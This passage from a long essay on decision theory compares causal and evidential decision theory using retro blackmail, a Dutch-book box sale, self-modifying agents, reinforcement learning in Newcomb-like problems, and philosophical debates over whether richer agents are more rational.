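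### Exploiting an earlier version of the agent

Retro blackmail can seem unfair because the adversary exploits the agent's original code, even though the agent may have improved itself many times since. If this always works, an agent that began with CDT remains vulnerable no matter which decision theory it later adopts.

But the researcher follows the earlier version forward only to find out what the present agent will do. She doesn't threaten the earlier version, and she can't make it do anything. Her prediction includes the point where the agent could have adopted the patch. If two agents start with the same goals, information and opportunity, but only one has original code that would lead it to adopt the patch, she leaves that one alone. The other is exposed to blackmail because it rejects the patch, thinking that it is too late.

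The case is different if the agent abandoned CDT because somebody else replaced its decision procedure, since the original code contains no sign of the replacement. If the researcher has heard about it, she will take it into account and may well expect a refusal. If she hasn't, she will base her prediction on the old agent and deploy the virus. No decision theory can protect an agent from a blackmailer who is wrong about it, so the new agent will lose at least $100 million whether it pays or refuses.

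This gives the agent's owners some protection. If the researcher deploys the virus, she gains $100 million if the agent pays and loses $150 million if it refuses, so she would need to be more than 60% sure of being paid even if she didn't mind risk. She is very averse to risk, so she would need to be even surer. The older her copy of the code, the more likely it is that somebody has since changed the agent in ways she can't foresee.

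### How easily someone could get the original code

Access to the code is the most realistic part of the story. Programmers routinely keep backups and old versions, former employees may have copies, and nobody can take back code that its owner has published. Neal points out that digital computers are designed to let people copy a program's state exactly. If both received the same inputs, someone could run the copy on a faster computer and get a perfect prediction before the original decides. Nobody can do this to a person, because quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a brain, and Neal suspects that for some people even a very good copy would often choose differently.

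The condition about inputs is serious because an agent that trades shares constantly takes in new prices, and after a few years its behaviour may depend on them far more than on its original code. Someone with only the code could not predict which shares it will buy next Tuesday. But retro blackmail requires a much easier prediction, whether the agent will reject the patch. If the researcher knows that it is a CDT agent and that it hasn't been able to take the simulation reply, she knows the answer. She might not need the code, since a published description of how the agent makes decisions would be enough.

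The assumption that anyone has such an agent to blackmail is less realistic. Soares and Fallenstein call a true CDT agent impractical because it would have to know everything about the world and work out the expected utility of every possible action. They use it as a model of what practical systems would approximate if their designers built them to reason causally. A rough approximation might adopt the patch by mistake, or because its designers had taught it never to pay blackmailers. It would then be safe from the researcher, provided she could tell from its original code that it would adopt the patch.

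## An offer that takes money from an agent that can foresee the loss

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a sale in which a CDT agent can keep all its money by declining. It buys anyway, although it could have worked out the day before that its purchase would lose money on average. A defender of CDT can blame the situation for poor results in Newcomb's problem, where the agent still gains at least $1,000, and in the blackmail case, where an agent that pays could not avoid a loss once the virus was in place. That excuse is harder to make for the sale, because the agent could have avoided the loss by declining.

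### Two boxes at a dollar each

A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected it not to buy, so only B2 contains money if she expected it to buy B1, and both do if she expected it to buy neither. She is right 75% of the time. The buyer knows this and has no way of randomising its choice that she can't foresee.

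Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of containing $3. The buyer therefore loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25), and the seller gains the same amount. An EDT agent declines the offer because it expects this loss.

A CDT agent holds fixed its probabilities for what the seller predicted. Let these be p₁ for B1, p₂ for B2 and p₀ for neither.

- B1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂
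- B2 contains money with probability p₀ + p₁

The two figures add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Buying that box has an expected value of at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and declining is worth nothing, so the agent buys. For example, if it is 60% sure that the seller expected it to buy B1 and 40% sure that she expected B2, it expects to gain $0.80 from B2 after paying the price, so it buys B2. Once it sees itself choose B2, it believes that the box is probably empty and values it at $0.75, which is less than the $1 it paid.

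The offer still works if the seller is right about which box the agent will buy only 51% of the time, rather than 75%, as long as she puts $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The agent still expects to gain at least a cent, and the seller makes about a cent per sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where people are predictable enough that one online program had won 61% more rounds than it lost after about 2.2 million rounds.

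### Paying to cancel the sale

In the longer version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether the buyer will accept this offer, and the buyer can't commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

On Monday, a CDT agent treats its Tuesday choice as something to forecast. It knows that it will buy a box and that three in four of the boxes it buys are empty. It expects to lose 25 cents on average if it goes ahead, so it pays 20 cents to cancel. It could have kept the 20 cents by refusing both offers.

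This is a Dutch book, a set of choices that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. In the single sale, the buyer comes out $2 ahead one time in four and loses only on average, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about how to calculate that kind of average. In the longer version, it loses 20 cents whatever the boxes contain. Dutch books are awkward for causal theorists in particular, because some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch book arguments. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to accept such arguments for expected utility but not against causal decision theory.

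The seller doesn't need to know more than the agent, because somebody else could make the prediction and fill the boxes, and the seller could pass them on without looking inside. One might otherwise object that a proper Dutch book doesn't rely on the bookmaker knowing more than the victim.

Paying on Monday is sensible, given what will happen on Tuesday. An EDT agent that knew it would be using CDT by Tuesday would pay too. The CDT agent's forecast on Monday is accurate, but all it can do with the forecast is pay to avoid making its next decision.

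### Rewriting before and after the prediction

Oesterheld and Conitzer don't let the buyer edit its own code, but we can easily apply the test from the earlier cases. Suppose the seller takes any rewrite into account and still predicts the Tuesday choice with 75% accuracy.

If the agent can rewrite itself on Saturday, before the seller makes her prediction, it expects to lose $0.25 by staying as it is and nothing by becoming an agent that declines. It therefore makes the change, and would pay up to 25 cents to do so. As in the token trade, the new rule has to survive later edits. By Monday the seller has probably filled both boxes because she expects the agent to decline, so a CDT agent that still controls its own edits would delete the rule and buy a box.

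If the agent's first chance comes on Monday, after the prediction, it has these options:

| Choice on Monday | Value by the agent's calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave its code alone | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Pay to cancel the sale | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Become an agent that declines | $0 | $0 |
| Become an agent that buys the box more likely to be full | at least $0.50 | −$0.25 |

The agent rewrites itself to buy a particular box and loses 25 cents on average. It would have lost only 20 cents if it couldn't rewrite itself, because on Monday it would have treated its Tuesday choice as something to forecast. Since it can settle that choice on Monday, it instead compares the boxes while holding the seller's prediction fixed, just as it would have done on Tuesday.

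An engineer might instead offer the agent a single patch on Monday that makes it decline both boxes. In retro blackmail, the patch never looked better than leaving the code alone. Here, whether the agent wants the patch depends on whether it expects to accept it. If it expects to reject the patch, it foresees losing 25 cents, so it wants the patch. If it expects to accept, it thinks both boxes are probably full, so it would rather stay free to buy one.

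A Son-of-CDT written on Saturday would still buy from a seller who made her prediction before Saturday or based it on the original code.

### Whether a causal theorist has to buy a box

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends buying. In the version of CDT he prefers, an act must have the highest expected utility given the agent's beliefs at the time of choice, which already reflect what it is about to do. Philosophers call an act that passes this kind of test ratifiable. Buying B1 fails because an agent that has settled on B1 thinks the money is in B2. Declining also fails, because an agent that has settled on declining thinks there is money in both.

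Schwarz concludes that the agent should remain undecided. If the seller can foresee that indecision but not which box the agent will end up choosing, she can only guess which box to fill. The agent then finds $3 half the time and makes 50 cents on average. It does better than an EDT agent and has no reason to pay 20 cents on Monday.

A computer program may not be able to rely on this, because if it is deterministic and the seller has its source code, she can work out how its indecision will end. Giving the program a coin to toss doesn't solve the problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that ordinary CDT never requires an agent to toss one, and they describe a seller who empties both boxes if she sees the buyer randomise. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so a CDT agent would go back to choosing a box without tossing it.

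Neal has a more general doubt about predicting agents who keep changing their minds. He discusses Newcomb insurance, a problem of Ahmed's in which a player chooses one or two boxes and then bets on whether the predictor was right. Neal imagines a player who registers her tentative choice with a button, knowing only that a hidden timer will stop within the next few minutes. Whenever she chooses one option, she comes to think the other is better, so she keeps pressing, and her final choice is in effect random. He argues that nobody could stage this problem without technology that simulates the player's thoughts. His doubt is reasonable for people, but if a deterministic program wavered in the same way, someone who had its code and knew when the timer would stop could calculate its final choice.

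Schwarz accepts that if the seller can foresee how indecision ends, the agent has no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. He finds it intuitive that declining is still better than buying. He could also understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. On that view, someone who expects to buy a box should pay the 20 cents.

The intuition that the agent should decline is right, but the causal calculation doesn't support it. Whatever the agent believes about the prediction, it expects taking one of the boxes to earn it at least 50 cents more than declining. A causal theorist who recommends declining therefore needs some further principle.

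Schwarz has a better answer to another of Ahmed's Dutch books, which he discusses in *A dutch book against CDT?* Pressing a button costs $1 if a predictor expected it and pays $1 if she didn't. The player can then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. Someone who presses and bets loses $0.50 for certain. But not pressing is also a stable choice, and with the bet it should make $0.50. Schwarz's version of CDT picks the best stable choice, so it avoids the loss. This doesn't work in the sale of the boxes, because a good enough seller leaves no stable choice.

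### Treating the Tuesday buyer as somebody else

Other causalists accept the sure loss but deny that it reveals a mistake. In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can say that the agent's preferences change because of the scan. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that no such event happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller has already made her prediction, and the agent learns nothing new. The only change is that the agent now has to make the choice that was still ahead of it on Monday.

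Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, thinks this change is enough, because an agent controls only what it does now and so should treat its later acts like another person's. Neither player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can bring about mutual cooperation alone. Likewise, each of an agent's choices can be right even though a different sequence would have been better.

His example is Newcomb insurance. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and the other box is always empty. The player also bets on the prediction. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Schwarz's version of CDT recommends taking one box and betting that the prediction was right, which gains $125 if it was and loses $75 if it wasn't. If the player had taken both boxes and bet the other way, she would have had $50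 more, whichever prediction had been made. Schwarz replies that she could not have switched both choices at either stage.

*Escaping the Cycle*, by Gallow, calls this kind of predictable loss an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". People who each graze too many sheep can ruin a shared pasture even though each acts rationally. In the same way, an agent that can't bind its later choices can ruin itself through a series of rational ones. Gallow's example has three boxes and a predictor. Whichever box a causal theorist picks first, it then pays $60 to swap it for another.

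Schwarz rejects the comparison because a tragedy of the commons needs people who want different things, whereas the agent wants the same total payoff at every stage. He thinks Gallow's case is more like Newcomb's problem, because the predictor arranges the boxes to the disadvantage of causal theorists. This would be a weaker defence of buying from Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller. She fills more boxes for agents that decline, but those agents don't get the money, and a CDT agent could also decline and leave with $0.

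Gallow's defence also applies only to agents that can't bind themselves. An agent that can rewrite itself on Monday can bind itself, and it commits to buying.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two ways of modifying CDT. One is to have the agent follow on Tuesday whatever plan it would have committed to on Monday. It would then refuse to pay the 20 cents, because refusing both offers is a better plan than paying. But if it were offered the boxes without an earlier decision from which to plan, it would still buy one and lose 25 cents on average. Its choices would also depend on irrelevant history. In Newcomb's problem, someone who had to decide whether to eat a peppermint before Omega's scan might take one box, because they could plan from that decision, while someone who had no such decision would take both.

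The other is to let the agent consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set under which it does worst. In one set B1 is probably empty, and in another B2 is, so neither is worth buying. This agent declines both but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is better under every set. The sale is therefore not in itself an argument against two-boxing. A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an essay with a related argument, similarly notes that its Dutch book seems to work only in problems like Death in Damascus, not everywhere that CDT and EDT disagree. In that problem, a man must choose between two cities, and Death has gone to the one where he predicted the man would be.

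Judging by the worst case can make an agent miss out on large gains. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested an agent of this general kind on two simulated slot machines, the better of which occasionally carried a disastrous penalty. When only 1% of the simulated worlds had the penalty, the agent's median shortfall against the best possible play was 39.6, versus 0.4 for an ordinary learner with accurate prior probabilities.

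### Learning from payoffs

A person who bought twenty of these boxes and found fifteen empty would probably stop, whatever theory of choice they held. An artificial agent might learn in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that have brought the highest rewards.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what happens when a program's rewards depend on its policy as well as its action. One of their examples is a self-driving car. Careful driving looks good when the car does it on randomly chosen days, because other drivers don't know which days those are. But they cut in front of the car if it is known always to drive carefully.

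The programs in the study keep an estimate of what each action pays, mostly choose the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes try another. In the study's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how often the program takes one box but can't foresee each individual choice. Taking one box pays 10 or 0, and taking both pays 15 or 5. In either case, the probability of getting the higher amount equals the probability that the program takes one box.

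| How often it takes one box | Average from one box | Average from both boxes | Average overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% of the time | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% of the time | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% of the time | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Never | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The program compares the two middle columns, where taking both boxes always pays 5 more, so it takes both more often and its overall average falls from 10 towards 5. The last column shows the problem, but the program never compares the overall averages of different policies. Its occasional trials give the causal answer for the same reason as the experiment in which an outsider assigns acts to agents at random.

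Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program keeps exploring, forms accurate estimates and increasingly picks the actions it rates highest, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable here if every action it takes is best given that the program follows that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the program can therefore settle only on taking both boxes, which is CDT's answer, even though it has no causal model. A program that stopped exploring early could keep taking only one box by luck.

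It may also never settle on a policy. Every problem Bell and colleagues consider has a ratifiable policy, provided the rewards change smoothly with the policy. In Death in Damascus, that policy is to choose each city half the time. A program that always gives most of its probability to one action can't settle on it. In a lopsided version, where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, programs that vary their probabilities more gradually often did settle on that policy. But they also construct a problem with three actions in which even these programs almost surely never settle.

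The results depend on what the predictor can foresee. In the more common version of Newcomb's problem, she predicts every choice with the same accuracy, including those the program makes at random. If she is right 90% of the time, the average payoffs the program observes will match the ones EDT calculates, so the program will learn to take one box.

The sale of the boxes is easier to learn from than Newcomb's problem, because declining pays $0 whatever the seller predicts, which gives a program a fixed standard to compare buying against. Suppose the program faces the sale many times and keeps a running average of what each option has paid. If the seller foresees each purchase with 75% accuracy, buying loses $0.25 on average, and the program stops buying. If she knows only its general habits, a program that usually declines will find $3 when it tries a box, and will start buying. She then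 leaves the box it buys most often empty, and the average for that box falls. Apart from its trials, the program buys a box only while that box's average is above zero, so it can't go on losing money for long.

### Learning through a causal model

A CDT agent that understands how the sale works would interpret the same losses differently. Suppose it has bought a hundred boxes and found 75 of them empty, and that its purchases don't affect the seller's later predictions. The record confirms that the seller is right about 75% of the time, which the agent already believed.

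Each time the agent bought an empty box, the other one contained $3, because the seller fills the box she expects it to leave. According to its causal model, then, declining would have saved it $1 on each of those 75 occasions, but buying the other box would have earned it $2. Further losses can't change its conclusion that buying the right box is better than declining. They may alter the probabilities it assigns to the next prediction, but under any probabilities at least one box has an expected profit of 50 cents or more. If the seller offered to cancel the sale each week for a fee, the agent would pay her $20 over a hundred weeks.

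At least in the sale, experience can therefore correct an agent that judges its acts by their past payoffs. It doesn't correct an agent that uses experience only to estimate the facts in a causal model, because the agent already has those facts right.

A program could also learn the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work in which such learners end up with the policy that has the highest evidential expected utility. In their version of Newcomb's problem, such a learner would compare the figures in the table's last column and choose 10 over 5. They also suggest training a program to predict its payoff from its policy, but leave open how practical this would be.

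Aryal and colleagues have since built an agent that evaluates policies directly. In their version of Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1 and the other up to $10, and the agent takes only one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, which is the best policy. The test shows that an agent can calculate the right answer if it compares policies and treats the prediction as depending on the policy. But because the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, the test doesn't show whether an agent could learn from its losses that it ought to compare policies.

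## Whether an agent that sees others do better has a reason to change

A CDT agent that learns nothing from its own losses could still look at how other agents do. In Newcomb's problem, it would see almost everyone who takes one box leave with $1,000,000 and almost everyone who takes both leave with $1,000. Philosophers call the argument from this record "why ain'cha rich?", after the question one-boxers ask two-boxers. Causal decision theorists have had an answer since the 1970s. If that answer is sound, the record gives the agent no reason to rewrite itself.

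### Rachel and Irene

James Joyce gives the answer in *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), where he replaces the boxes with a bank account. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) quotes the set-up. On a Monday, a rich psychologist who is very good at predicting people offers someone a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he paid $1,000,000 into her account if he expected her to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected her to accept it. The payoffs are the same as with the boxes, but it is more obvious that refusing the bill on Monday does not put money in the account the Friday before.

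Rachel accepts the bill and has $1,000, while Irene refuses hers and has $1,000,000. In the exchange that follows, which Yudkowsky quotes at length, Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich. Rachel replies that she is not the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse. She knew this and knew that he knew it, so she had good reason to think that her account was empty and that $1,000 was the most she could get.

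Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Joyce has Rachel say yes. Being like Irene would have made her rich, so it would be silly to say no, even though a committed causal theorist might seem bound to. Irene takes this as an admission that Rachel was wrong to take the $1,000. But Rachel was wishing for Irene's options, and she still disagrees with Irene's choice. She thinks a person should take the $1,000 whichever type she is.

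The distinction is clearer if Rachel swaps one thing at a time:

| | Rachel accepts the bill | Rachel refuses the bill |
|---|---|---|
| **With her own bank account** | $1,000 | $0 |
| **With Irene's bank account** | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

Rachel would be richer than Irene if she had Irene's account and made her own choice, but she would have nothing if she kept her own account and copied Irene's choice. She therefore envies only the money in Irene's account. She could also ask Irene why Irene isn't richer, since Irene had a million dollars and turned down another thousand.

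Rachel also can't act on this wish. Arbital quotes Joyce's remark that there is "nothing she can do now to alter her type". Even if she were a program, rewriting herself on Monday would only cost her $1,000, as it would after Omega's scan. A CDT agent can therefore see agents like Irene get rich, agree that it would have been better off as one of them, and still find no reason to edit its code.

### Rewards for irrational people

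Allan Gibbard and William Harper had made a similar point in 1978. They grant that one-boxers and two-boxers both want to be millionaires and that usually only the one-boxers succeed. They conclude that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays for predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), changed "rewarded" to "pre-rewarded" to avoid suggesting that the irrational act brings in the money. He also asked whether one-boxers have to accept this conclusion. They can agree that a predictor could pay people to be irrational, but they needn't accept that Omega does so, because they don't think taking one box is irrational.

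Nobody seriously doubts that being irrational could benefit an agent. The online essay *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* gives the example of a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose reasoning is above some minimal standard. Someone who knew the demon was coming would be wise to lower their reasoning below that standard before it arrived.

Parfit holds that a rational person can have good reason to become irrational, and that the acts that follow are still irrational. He applied this view to the islander threatened with a bomb, and his best-known example is a man whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight. A stranger could rescue him, and he promises to pay her a reward when he gets home. But he is bad at lying, and he never does what he expects to be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him than not paying, so he knows he will break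 his promise. The stranger can see this in his face and drives off without him.

Arbital sets the reward at $1,000 and the value of the traveller's life at $1,000,000. A CDT traveller that could rewrite itself before the driver looked at its face would become an agent that pays. The rewrite would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of rescue by just a tenth of a percentage point. Once the traveller was safely in town, the same rewrite would only cost it $1,000. An EDT agent wouldn't pay in town either, since it would already know it was safe.

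David Gauthier drew the opposite conclusion from cases like this. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), from which Greene quotes, he calls a disposition rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well by his choices as he would with any other disposition. He also held that a rational disposition makes the acts it produces rational, even when a different act would have served him better at the time. Gauthier would therefore say that a traveller who pays in town acts rationally, while Parfit would say that he acts irrationally, from a disposition he was right to acquire.

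The demon is awkward for Gauthier. Poor reasoning is the best disposition to have when the demon is around, so his principle seems to imply that every blunder that results is rational. A defender has to distinguish the demon from the driver, and can do so because the driver doesn't care how her passenger thinks. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and fuel, and a selfish driver will make the trip only for passengers who will pay her $100. She would rescue someone who would pay out of habit, or because of an arithmetic mistake, as readily as someone who would pay after careful reasoning.

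### Losses that count against no theory

Soares accepts that some games are unfair to a player, and gives an example in *An introduction to Newcomblike problems*. Every player submits a program that presses either a green button or a blue one. The host checks which button one particular player's program will press, then gives $10 to everyone whose program presses the other button. That player would lose with any program, so we can't learn anything from the loss about how the program makes decisions.

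Yudkowsky's example is the Alphabetical Box. A superintelligence shows a parent two boxes, A containing $1,000 and B containing $2,000. It will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she picks the box that comes first alphabetically, and picks it for that reason alone. It can read her thoughts, so taking box A to save the girl doesn't count. A human parent might be unable to comply. An AI with access to its own code could add an exception that makes it choose alphabetically, without considering the consequences, for one hour on one morning.

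Yudkowsky thinks the AI should add the exception, and that this does not count against expected utility. So a theory is not defective merely because someone who follows it would sometimes prefer to follow another. Reflective consistency is therefore too strict a test unless it is restricted.

The test of reflective consistency is also too easy to pass. Isaac Asimov said that he would take only the box with the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky imagines a CDT agent with similar pride, which values clear thinking so highly that no bribe could persuade it to become a one-boxer, even before Omega's scan. This agent is reflectively consistent only because it overwhelmingly wants to stay as it is. The test is informative only about agents that want the money and don't mind how they get it.

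He solves this by counting only losses on fair problems. A problem is fair in his sense, or "decision-determined", if the only thing about an agent that affects its payoff is what it chooses, or would choose, in the situations it faces there. The Alphabetical Box is unfair because the payoff depends on how the agent reaches its choice. The button game is unfair because pressing green can win one player $10 and another nothing.

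Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard. Omega fills box B for anyone who will take only that box, whether they follow EDT, follow a logical decision theory or always pick the first option in alphabetical order. Nozick's original version narrowly fails this standard because his predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who would decide by tossing a coin.

To judge whether a problem is fair, one has to look at the rule that generates the payoffs, because a record of who did well is not enough. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines, A and B. Everyone who has taken A was ill for a week, and everyone who has taken B was ill for a month. But people with a certain gene would be ill for only a day after taking B, and by chance none of them has ever tried it. Someone who knows she has the gene and what it does should take B, despite the record. In Newcomb's problem, the payoffs depend on no fact about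 the player except her choice.

Yudkowsky concludes that CDT systematically loses on a fair problem and that its followers know this in advance. He describes an agent, Gloria, that looks up the average payoff for each kind of chooser in a fair problem and makes the choice with the highest average. In Newcomb's problem, Gloria takes one box. No agent can do better than Gloria on average in a fair problem. Yudkowsky thinks a CDT agent that could prepare would turn itself into Gloria completely. But as the example of the scan at six o'clock showed, it would do so only for predictions that are still to come.

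Causal decision theorists can also define a fair problem as one whose payoffs depend only on what the agent has actually done. No one does better than a CDT agent in problems of that kind. Newcomb's problem isn't fair by this definition, because the predictor acts on something the player hasn't done yet. Schwarz similarly objects that the player's winnings depend partly on what is in the opaque box, which she can't control.

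Each definition of a fair problem permits the kinds of influence that one theory takes into account. Arbital comes close to conceding this with an example in which Omega would have bombed an orphanage two days ago if it had foreseen that logical decision theorists would pick up a certain $20 note from the street. A CDT agent picks up the note and believes that a logical decision theorist could have done the same without causing any harm. By the causal standard, the problem is fair and the logical decision theorist has passed up $20 for no reason.

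The desert driver is still a good argument for the broader definition. She wants to know what the agent will do before she commits herself, as lenders, employers and business partners do, and she isn't rewarding a way of thinking. A CDT agent will keep many promises to protect its reputation, but that doesn't help with people who judge it correctly without having seen its past behavior.

### Whether a type is like an eye colour

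Several philosophers have recently asked what, if anything, success shows about rationality. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells defends Rachel's position with a problem called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, except that the opaque one contains $1,000,000 if an observer judged yesterday that the player has blue eyes. A blue-eyed player who takes one box every month will soon be much richer than a green-eyed player who takes both. Yet the blue-eyed player would get $1,000 more each month by taking both boxes, while the green-eyed player could not have done any better.

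Wells thinks one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem for the same reason. If the predictor works from a brain scan, one-boxers tend to have some neural property that two-boxers lack. People with that property usually get a chance at the million, so their wealth reflects their opportunities. Wells takes success as a sign of rationality only when everyone has the same opportunities, as when a fair coin decides what is in the opaque box.

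The comparison between Bluecomb and Newcomb's problem fails when the agent can modify itself in advance. A green-eyed CDT agent has no reason to become a one-boxer in Bluecomb, even before the observer looks at it, because the change wouldn't make its eyes blue. In Newcomb's problem, the same change is worth $999,000 if the agent makes it before the scan, because its opportunities there depend on how it decides. Wells could reply that once the scan is over, the agent can no more control the neural property than its eye colour.

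Yudkowsky argues that Rachel wishes only to be someone who would refuse the bill, for whatever reason, and that whether she refuses is what she is deciding. She isn't wishing for different genes or a particular way of thinking. Arbital adds that she is the type who accepts the bill only because she reasons that it is too late to be any other type.

That doesn't quite answer Rachel, who is deciding whether to take a banknote. The deposit is a separate matter. Arbital borrows Gary Drescher's observation that someone who raises a hand today settles a fact about the universe a billion years ago, namely that it was in a state that would lead to the hand being raised. So a fact about the past can depend on what a person does now. A causal theorist can accept this for facts that are partly about today, but last Friday's bank balance isn't such a fact.

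### Which agents to compare

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow sets out the dispute as a conversation between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, has them play against a predictor who is right 90% of the time, and they argue about average winnings over many rounds:

| | Boxes as a one-boxer usually finds them | Boxes as a two-boxer usually finds them |
|---|---|---|
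| **Taking one box** | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| **Taking both boxes** | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares $900,000 with $101,000 because those are the amounts the two kinds of player win. Chloe thinks this comparison is unfair, since Erica usually has more money in front of her. Chloe instead compares the two choices when the boxes hold the same amount, and taking both then always makes $1,000 more. She thinks rational players get the most money they can from the boxes in front of them, though they may still end up poorer than others.

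Chloe's standard causes a problem in a game with two doors. A predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind the door she expects the player not to choose. Whichever door Chloe always picks, she averages $20 per round, and the other door would have averaged $80. Both choices are wrong by her standard, so she has to revise it.

In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz argues that neither side can justify its way of comparing results without assuming its own theory. Everyone agrees that results are comparable only between people who face the same choice. If a host gives causal theorists a five-star menu and offers evidential theorists only rotten rat meat or stale bread, the causal theorists will eat better, but nobody will conclude that their theory is true. People disagree, however, about what makes two choices the same. Schwarz thinks that everything outside the agent's control must be the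 same, including what is in the box. Ahmed, who defends EDT, thinks that what the agent knows must be. Functional decision theorists will even compare a player who sees a million in a transparent box with one who sees an empty box.

Schwarz admits that he has no neutral argument for his own standard. In his earlier review of functional decision theory, he noted that which agent does better depends on what one compares. Among agents already in the same situation, the CDT agent does better, for example by paying once it has been blackmailed, but functional decision theory often does better if one also counts the situations that agents get into because of their dispositions. Schwarz thinks this second comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime, but he doesn't think it shows which choices are rational.

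### Success as an argument against EDT

The same kind of argument can count against EDT. Schwarz takes an example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before betting, the agent hears from a perfect predictor whether its bet will win. An EDT agent prefers the Red Sox if told it will win, because it would win $2 instead of $1, and also if told it will lose, because it would lose $1 instead of $2. It therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game on average, while a CDT agent bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents.

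Wells designed a case to give everyone equal opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, for no added benefit. On average, players gain $1,000 if they take the box for free and lose $2,000 if they buy it. A predictor foresees the player's choice and then sets a light. She turns it on if the box contains a cheque and the player will take it for free, and off if it contains an invoice and the player will buy it. Otherwise she tosses a coin to set the light. The player can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to look.

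Suppose the predictor is perfect. If an EDT agent sees that the light is on, it values buying at $3,000 and taking the box for free at about $2,667. If the light is off, it values them at about −$3,667 and −$4,000. It would buy either way, so it expects to lose $2,000 on average if it looks. It pays the $2,000 fee instead, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000.

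Ahmed replies that the two agents aren't in the same position when they decide about the fee, because they expect to choose differently later. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, answers that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer expects an empty box and a one-boxer expects a full one. If different expectations make a comparison unfair, EDT's supporters can't use their best argument, which is that one-boxers end up richer.

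Weatherson adds a case of his own in which those expectations play no part. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and says "up" or "down". A demon who can predict the player's strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. The player scores as follows:

| | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads, says "up"** | 40 | 400 |
| **Heads, says "down"** | 0 | 0 |
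| **Tails, says "up"** | 28 | 40 |
| **Tails, says "down"** | 44 | 0 |

Everyone says "up" after heads. After tails, an EDT agent says "down", because that guarantees it 44, while "up" would bring 34 on average. But the demon can then infer from the agent's word how the coin landed, so the agent scores only 40 after heads and averages 42 overall. An agent following a causal theory that Gallow has defended says "up" every time, so the demon has to guess at random and the agent averages 127.

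If the 400 in the table were less than 60, the EDT agent would do better. But the two agents choose differently only after tails, when neither considers that number. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't consistently appeal to which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start, because neither theory uses that standard to evaluate choices. He leaves open whether logical decision theorists can appeal to it. They have a stronger case for doing so, because they think an agent should choose its whole strategy at once, and a player who did that would take the 400 into account.

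These cases also show that EDT, like CDT, lacks reflective consistency. An EDT agent that could rewrite itself before seeing Wells's light would adopt a rule to take the box for free, saving the $2,000 fee.

### Where the two sides part

Greene describes the disagreement over Newcomb's problem in terms of experiments. A pharmacologist tests a drug by varying it and holding everything else constant. A decision theorist can do the same in thought, but has to decide what to vary. If she varies the act and holds the prediction constant, people who take both boxes get $1,000 more than people who take one. If she varies the decision theory that people follow, and the predictor is accurate about all of them, those whose theory tells them to take one box get far more. Both results concern causes and effects, so Greene thinks people can agree about causation and still disagree about the problem.

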